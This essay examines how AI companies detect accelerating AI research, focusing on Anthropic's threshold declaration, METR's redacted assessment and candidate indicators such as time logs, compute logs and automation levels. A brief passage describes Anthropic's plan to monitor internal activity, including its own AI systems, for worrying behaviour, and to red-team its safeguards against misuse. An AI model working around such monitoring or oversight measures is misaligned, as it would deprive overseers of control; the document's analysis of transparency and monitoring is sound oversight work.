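Anthropic withheld its estimates of algorithmic progress, which is a serious loss. Faster research should show up in algorithms before it shows up in finished models, and outsiders could have used the estimates to test the formulas that connect researcher uplift with overall progress. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a record of which improvements worked best would help a competitor. It is less clear why the company could not publish a single rounded figure for the change in the rate of progress.

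Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the AECI is only the case it was allowed to make, and that the redacted evidence is stronger. That may be so, but METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very uncertain how to combine it. Seeing it could therefore have left readers less sure of the 2× figure. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

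Some remedies would not require publishing everything. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then see the unredacted report, ideally without passing it on to competitors. A second evaluator with the same access could also independently estimate AI's share. If it also arrived at 80%, readers would have more reason to trust the figure, even without seeing the data.

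### The share prospectus

Anthropic announced its own decision in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October. A US company files this document, which includes a preliminary prospectus for investors, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. The company can amend the filing until it takes effect, and Anthropic did so twice in the fifteen days after the first version. Zinner compared the three versions.

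On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration in our rate of development" until later. In an amendment on 2 November, the company added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until after it had happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR dates the acceleration to October 2025. That fits this admission, because Anthropic still thought in February 2026 that its pace was steady, and in April it could not tell how much the pace had increased.

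On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence from the earlier text: "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." The company wrote that it was still assessing the data and the implications, and that further reports would follow.

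Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its safety policy page, where the latest dated entry was still the August risk report. People who followed the company's safety publications could therefore have missed the decision, which Anthropic disclosed to prospective shareholders in its prospectus. Buyers of shares can sue over misleading statements in a registration statement, while redactions in a safety report carry no comparable risk. That may be why Anthropic admitted the late detection in the prospectus, although it has not said so.

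### Met on expectation

Anthropic could reach this decision because its policy counts a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, and a forecast can shorten the resulting delay. Suppose a company measures 1.9×, with a wide margin of error, and expects its next two models to bring the pace to 2.3×. It can start the new measures at once if it acts on that forecast, whereas waiting for the scores to establish a doubling may take another six to eight months.

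Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, is dated the day before the amendment. In it, the company wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is consistent with the statement in the prospectus because the two concern different things. The system card assesses only Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic judged was not close to being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers. The prospectus statement concerns how fast a series of models improves, including models that do not exist yet. When Mythos 5.2 speeds up research, the gain appears in its successors, so a forecast about them can meet the threshold even if Mythos 5.2 does not.

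A decision based on expectation is harder for outsiders to examine than one based on data. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them because Anthropic redacted them. Outsiders can't judge whether the forecast was reasonable, and they can't easily find out later whether it came true. Anthropic could fix this by publishing the rate of progress it expects over the next year and its margin of error, which would not help its competitors.

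The wording also raises the question of whether Anthropic could have acted in August, since the policy that lets it act on an expectation had been in force since 8 July. In the private version of its August report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2×, thought it plausible that the true figure was higher, and believed that AI was helping to sustain the pace. Its models also kept improving, so it had some reason to expect a doubling soon. However, Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, and most of the researchers involved still think it had not crossed the threshold by then. But if the same evidence would have been enough in November, the delay came from how Anthropic applied the word "expect" rather than from a lack of data.

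Anthropic was concerned about acceleration about two months before its formal decision. On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". On 2 November, three days before METR published its assessment, the company wrote that it might imminently meet the threshold. METR's assessment might still have influenced the decision, given its timing.

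### What Anthropic plans to do now

Anthropic warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude takes over more of the company's work, and that people might then struggle to understand and control those processes. Its main planned response, which the policy calls "eyes on everything", is to record all critical activity in AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, including the AI systems themselves.

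Anthropic also plans ambitious research on security and systematic tests of whether its models have the goals it intended. These tests would include examining the models' internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic has a more measurable aim for its safeguards against misuse. It wants its internal testers to become better at finding ways around them than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. These programmes pay outsiders for finding such flaws. Anthropic will describe its progress in its risk reports, which outside reviewers will examine.

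None of these plans requires Anthropic to slow down. The policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic promised in the Mythos 5.2 system card to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration. Kaplan's post of 4 December added capability scores for unreleased models up to November, a month after METR's investigation ended.

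## Whether any indicator gives early warning, as judged in 2026

METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic to October 2025, and the company declared its threshold met thirteen months later. Another measure could have shortened that delay only if it changed before the overall rate of progress did. Evaluators would also have needed to know roughly how much the rate changes when the measure does, to tell a 1.2× acceleration from a doubling. And the measure would have had to be hard to manipulate, because the company's own employees supply the numbers it has to act on.

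The amount of merged code changes early, because staff write code months before it contributes to a finished model. But the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic was compatible with researcher uplifts from about 1.6× to 2.8×. A company could also change this amount by telling its agents to write longer or shorter code.

### Proposals for what to measure

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on automated AI research for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) presents the workshop's findings. It groups the possible indicators into measures of general capability, benchmarks for AI research, and signs of how far automation has gone inside companies.

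Toner and colleagues doubt that any of these indicators will settle the argument. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress towards full automation or an early plateau. The two camps make different assumptions about how research works, so the same new data can fit both views. For example, one camp can interpret a rise in AI-written code as the start of a feedback loop, and the other as the result of a better programming tool. Toner and colleagues concluded that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect in advance or rule out, but that better access to indicators would still give a much clearer picture.

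In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed specific metrics and suggested who should collect each one. Companies would track their researchers' time, staff numbers, computing power and spending. Governments would set up confidential reporting, and outside groups would design surveys and make estimates from public sources. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together because none tracks automation perfectly. For example, if a company lets AI make more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in AI's work, the combination is more worrying than either change alone.

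AISI returned to the question in its primer of 30 November, which describes what evidence would help governments and the public track how AI is changing AI research. The primer notes that in some projects AI systems now also propose and test their own ideas, so a measure that covers only coding would miss part of the change.

### How researchers spend their time

Researchers change how they spend their days as soon as they can hand work to an AI agent, so how they divide their time is one of the earliest possible signals. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups develop time-tracking software for companies. The software could record how many hours people spend writing code, planning experiments, interpreting results and checking AI's work.

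Time records alone are hard to convert into a speed-up. In Kwa's model of Anthropic's code output, researchers with an uplift of about 2.8× could spend either 17% or 83% of their time on coding, depending on how well extra code substitutes for other work. If the coding share fell from 50% to 17%, an evaluator might conclude that AI had taken over the coding, but if it rose to 83%, they might think little had changed. Time records are much more useful alongside a count of the code, because an evaluator with both can tell which case applies.

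Time logs need a separate category for reviewing AI output. Suppose a researcher used to write code for 20 hours a week and now spends 5 hours instructing agents and 15 hours reviewing their code. If only the instructing were logged as coding, coding time would appear to fall by three quarters, but the researcher would have no more time for planning experiments than before. Any gain has to come from the agents producing more or better code in those 20 hours, which a time log doesn't measure.

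Only the company can collect these records, and staff may object to software that logs their working day. Chan and colleagues accept that privacy could be a reason to share some metrics only with auditors or key government officials. Staff could also mislabel their hours if they knew the figures would be used in a safety decision, although doing so every day is harder than distorting one survey answer.

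### Spending on computing power and on staff

If agents take over researchers' work, a company will probably spend a growing share of its research budget on the chips that run them and less on salaries. Chan and colleagues consider this capital share relatively easy for companies to track. Spending could change before the work does, since a company has to obtain chips before its agents can use them.

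But the capital share can also rise without automation. A company that spends $3 billion on computing power and $1 billion on researchers has a capital share of 75%. If it doubles its spending on computing power to train larger models and spends 50% more on researchers, the share rises to 80%, even if no AI agent has done any research.

The computing power that agents use for research inside the company is a better measure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to record it. The company would log every job on its chips, including its chip time, who ran it and which code and data it used. If an agent started a research job, the entry would identify that agent. Dean and Larsen designed the log to verify that a company is slowing down, but evaluators could also use it to calculate each day what share of experiments agents start themselves.

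The company would then convert the computing power of its different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% of computing power goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as not improving capabilities, and an auditor would verify the whole disclosure.

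A company could still misclassify capabilities work or move some of it to computers outside the log. Dean and Larsen estimate that stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if the company had strong reasons to cheat. They also want companies to publish the figures where misreporting has legal consequences, such as in financial disclosures. Anthropic's example supports this, since the company admitted in its share prospectus that it had recognised past accelerations late.

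Outsiders can already estimate a company's total computing power and staff numbers from public sources, but they can't see how much of that computing power goes to agents, a figure that would give earlier warning.

### The share of research that AI leads

A company can also rate how far AI has automated each kind of research work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) defines automation levels for its list of more than sixty research tasks.

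| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Looks things up, helps with brainstorming or polishes text | The work itself, as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Direct most of the work and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and join the parts together |
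| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included a graph of the levels of automation in the company's own research over time. AI led 1% of the research in March and 26% in August. Anthropic calls this level "leads" (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), which is also Epoch AI's name for level 4. The report also includes measurements of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its computing power.

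The graph changes quickly enough to be useful between two risk reports, but forecasts based on it depend on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line through the March and August figures reaches 50% in January 2027 and 100% in November 2027. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, and one drawn through the same two figures reaches 50% around the start of October 2026 and 90% in January 2027. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the graph and expects Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. He considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

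The relation between this share and the pace of research is also unclear. If AI took over 26% of researchers' hours and helped with nothing else, they would finish the same work 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). METR's estimate of the acceleration implies an uplift of roughly 4×, so most of the gain must come from work that people and AI do together or work that nobody did before.

New work can inflate the percentage of tasks that AI leads. Suppose a team does 100 tasks a month without AI, and agents then add 35 small tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. AI now leads 26% of the team's tasks (35 of 135), although people still do all of the original 100. Weighting tasks by their value to the research would fix this, but someone would have to judge that value. The percentage could also understate AI's role. Epoch AI warns that AI could make progress by routes that don't resemble human research,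 and a list of tasks based on what people do now would miss them.

A company rating itself also has a reason to choose "collaborates" over "leads" in a close case. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its own risk teams have, and to let them monitor these metrics. The evaluators could re-rate a random sample of tasks without knowing which levels the company chose.

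### Scores of unreleased models

Toner and colleagues note that researchers at AI companies often use new models in their work before the public gets them. A company can run its benchmarks on such a model as soon as training ends, so internal scores can show a change months before public ones. Internal scores still lag behind the speedup in research, because the company first has to build several models using its results.

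The acceleration is much clearer when the internal models are included. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that it shows up only then, but nostalgebraist also found a break in the public scores of Anthropic's models. Wildeford adds that companies can run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public can. A benchmark score at ordinary settings may therefore understate what a model contributes to research.

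A company that finishes many versions of a model can influence the trend by choosing which versions to include and what dates to give them. A rule set in advance would prevent this. For example, it could count every model above a certain amount of training compute and date each one to the day its training ended. Outsiders usually see none of these scores. Kaplan's December post was an exception, but it appeared after Anthropic had declared the threshold met.

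### Algorithmic gains at fixed computing power

A company can measure algorithmic progress directly by training small models with this month's methods and with last year's, using the same computing power, and comparing the results. According to Cotra, Anthropic has sometimes called the improvements "compute multipliers". A method that makes training 1.05 times as efficient has the same effect as 5% more computing power.

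Companies could detect a doubling much sooner from a running record of such gains than from benchmark scores. Suppose a typical improvement is worth 5%. A company whose algorithms become 3× more efficient in a normal year finds about two of these a month. To double its overall rate of progress while computing power grows as before, it would need a 27× gain in a year, according to the worked example in Anthropic's policy. That would take between five and six improvements a month, or about 17 a quarter instead of 6. Chance would almost never produce such a difference, so three months of records could be enough to detect the doubling, before the faster research had led to even one large finished model.

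The record should count improvements that worked rather than experiments run. A reader of Kwa's post on Anthropic's code output described testing product ideas faster than before but finding good ones about as often. Even improvements that work in small models may fail in large ones or overlap with one another, so the company would have to check periodically how much of the recorded gain survives in a full training run. The comparison also has to include reinforcement learning, which can greatly increase a model's capability while hardly changing its text prediction.

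More chips for experiments would also raise the number of improvements. The company could separate that effect from AI's contribution by recording, for each improvement, how much computing power the experiments used and whether a person or an agent proposed the idea, wrote the code and interpreted the result.

Of all these measures, this one best combines an early signal with a direct relation to the overall rate of progress. It is also among the hardest for outsiders to see, since Anthropic redacted its own estimates from METR's assessment.

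### The order of events at Anthropic

Only Anthropic has published enough data to compare the indicators. The table shows when each one first pointed to faster research or faster progress at Anthropic, and when outsiders learned of it.

| Indicator | First sign | Public from |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | August 2025: 1.5× productivity, up from 1.2× a year earlier | 2025 |
| Tests of research tasks | November 2025: close to saturation | November 2025 |
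| Code merged per contributor | Last quarter of 2025: 2.5× the 2021–2024 average | June 2026 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | Early 2026: growing 8× a year, up from 4.7× in 2025 | Spring 2026 |
| Benchmark trend (AECI) | April 2026: slope up 1.9× or 4.3×, depending on the breakpoint | April 2026 |
| Share of research that AI leads | March to August 2026: from 1% to 26% | September 2026 |
| Outside forecasts | November 2026: large revisions after METR's assessment | November 2026 |

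The survey and the task tests gave the earliest public signs, but many people did not believe them. In *Wunan's Shortform*, Wunan passed on a comment about the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reported saturated tests and a median productivity gain of 2×. The commenter argued that these results, taken at face value, would put progress ahead of even the most aggressive scenarios, but suspected that the survey figures were too high. A sceptical response in the same discussion began "I basically just don't believe it" and cited METR's finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. That objection was reasonable, and because of it, a signal available a year before Anthropic's decision changed few minds.

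Outsiders got the code figures late. Anthropic published them on 4 June 2026, according to The Searchless Journal's *Anthropic's Data Shows AI Is Now Building AI 8x Faster*, at least five months after the rise to 2.5×. The company could have tracked the rise daily in its own records.

The revenue figures Todd collected for the leading companies other than Google show how a combined trend can mislead. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3–4× a year and Anthropic's 10×. As Anthropic came to make up more of the total, total growth rose towards 10×, which didn't require either company to grow faster. A benchmark trend for the whole industry can steepen in the same way when a fast-improving company takes the lead.

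AI led only about 1% of Anthropic's research in March 2026, five months after the date METR gives for the start of the acceleration. The automation graph therefore gave no warning of that start. It may give better warning of further acceleration, since METR thinks AI became the main cause of the acceleration only later.

### Why one case validates none of them

METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the start of the acceleration. The table shows that staff noticed help from AI before their models improved faster, which would be encouraging if AI had caused the whole acceleration. But if a new training method set it off in October 2025, the August survey answers came first by coincidence, because they would have been just as high if nobody had found the method.

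Survey answers and code output had also been rising for some time. A measure that rises every quarter will rise before any acceleration, but it will also rise when the pace stays the same. Evaluators would need to know how often such a rise is not followed by acceleration, and they can't learn this from Anthropic's record. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, since even an indicator that works one time in twenty could pass its only test.

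OpenAI is the closest to a second case. By September 2026, its researchers were also writing more code and running more experiments, but its models show no break on the Epoch Capabilities Index comparable to the one in their text prediction. The activity measures may have given a false alarm, or the gains may not yet have reached released models.

Another problem with benchmark trends is that METR's main public evidence that Anthropic accelerated is itself one, so it can't show whether such trends detect acceleration correctly. Benchmark trends also differed on the industry's earlier acceleration. Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in its capabilities index, dated to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, dated to October 2024. If both reflect the rise of reasoning models, their dates for the same event are six months apart and their estimates of its size differ by more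 than a factor of two.

Tests of full automation still give reassuring results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early results from InnovationEval, a new test by Epoch AI. Someone relying on that test alone would have had no reason to suspect that progress at Anthropic had doubled.

Companies could make the next case more informative by writing down now which level of each indicator they would treat as a warning. Anyone who picks the levels after an acceleration can make almost any indicator seem to have given early warning.

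### Forecasts as an indicator

Forecasters outside the companies mostly expected less acceleration than METR found. The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts in August 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive model, with settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7× in November. They then inferred from METR's assessment that AI was speeding up progress by at least that much.

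The 1.7× figure comes from METR's estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the speedup. If that means 80% of the added speed, Anthropic would move at 1.2× its old pace without AI, so AI multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or 1.67. If the doubling is instead split into factors that multiply together, AI's factor is 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or 1.15. Both results round to 1.7×.

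According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. These forecasts may be less wrong than they look. If the overall pace is 1.3×, near the low end of what METR would find unsurprising, and AI still caused 80% of the increase, AI is speeding up progress by about 1.2×, which is within Greenblatt's range. If the pace has doubled but AI caused only 40% of the increase, AI's factor is about 1.3×. The size of the forecasters' error therefore depends heavily on the 80% figure, which outsiders can't check.

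The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts five days after METR published. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, would exist before 2029. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. In the runs of their main model where AI speeds up progress by 1.7× in November 2026, the median date is February 2027.

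Keeping only those runs means treating METR's estimate as correct. Suppose a forecaster believed the 4% and thought METR was five times as likely to report such a figure if it was true as if it was false. That forecaster should have raised the probability to about 17%, not to near certainty. Lifland and colleagues evidently trusted METR's evidence much more than their own model, which is defensible because METR had seen the company's data, which the model did not use. They also acknowledge that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

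There is a good case for forecasts despite the forecasters' poor record. Every other indicator records something that has already happened, and someone then has to work out what will follow. A forecast states what will follow, with a date and a probability, so it is a leading indicator by design. The forecasters who missed the acceleration lacked the inside data that METR later used. Mowshowitz argues that people inside the companies had already been warning publicly that their private information pointed to short timelines. Anthropic also had forecasts of how a future model would score, and it based its November decision partly on what it expected from models it had not yet built.

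Internal data don't guarantee a good forecast. In August, Anthropic had far more information than any outsider and still concluded that it was below the threshold. A company can also choose assumptions that give a convenient answer. If it published a new forecast every quarter, outsiders could compare earlier forecasts with what happened and decide how much to trust the next one.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose

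Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that the company's researchers work with coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, and that they contribute code faster and run more experiments. The agents take on increasingly complex tasks and succeed more often. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

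These measures should change early, but OpenAI warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with them. It reports a broad impression among its staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but has published no figure for its overall acceleration or for AI's share of it. The closest substitute is its series of text-prediction scores, which Pachocki published in November without each model's training compute.

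Google DeepMind discloses much less. Chan and colleagues cite a figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50% of Google's new code. The figure covers all of Google, not just the people who develop its AI models, and it doesn't show whether those people write more code than before. Google has also published the data Naam used to calculate how long a task its AI can handle in real work. Google DeepMind has disclosed nothing about researcher uplift, the share of research that AI leads, the scores of unreleased models, the rate of algorithmic progress or the overall acceleration.

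Toner and colleagues found in January that public evidence depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release, and that the first transparency laws for advanced AI did not focus on signs of research automation. The confidential reporting that Chan and colleagues propose could cover companies that publish little. Governments might release only industry totals, so that competitors would learn nothing about a particular company. But a total can also hide a speedup at one company, which a safety policy is meant to catch. If one of three equally fast companies doubles its rate of progress and the other two stay the same, their combined rate rises by only a third.
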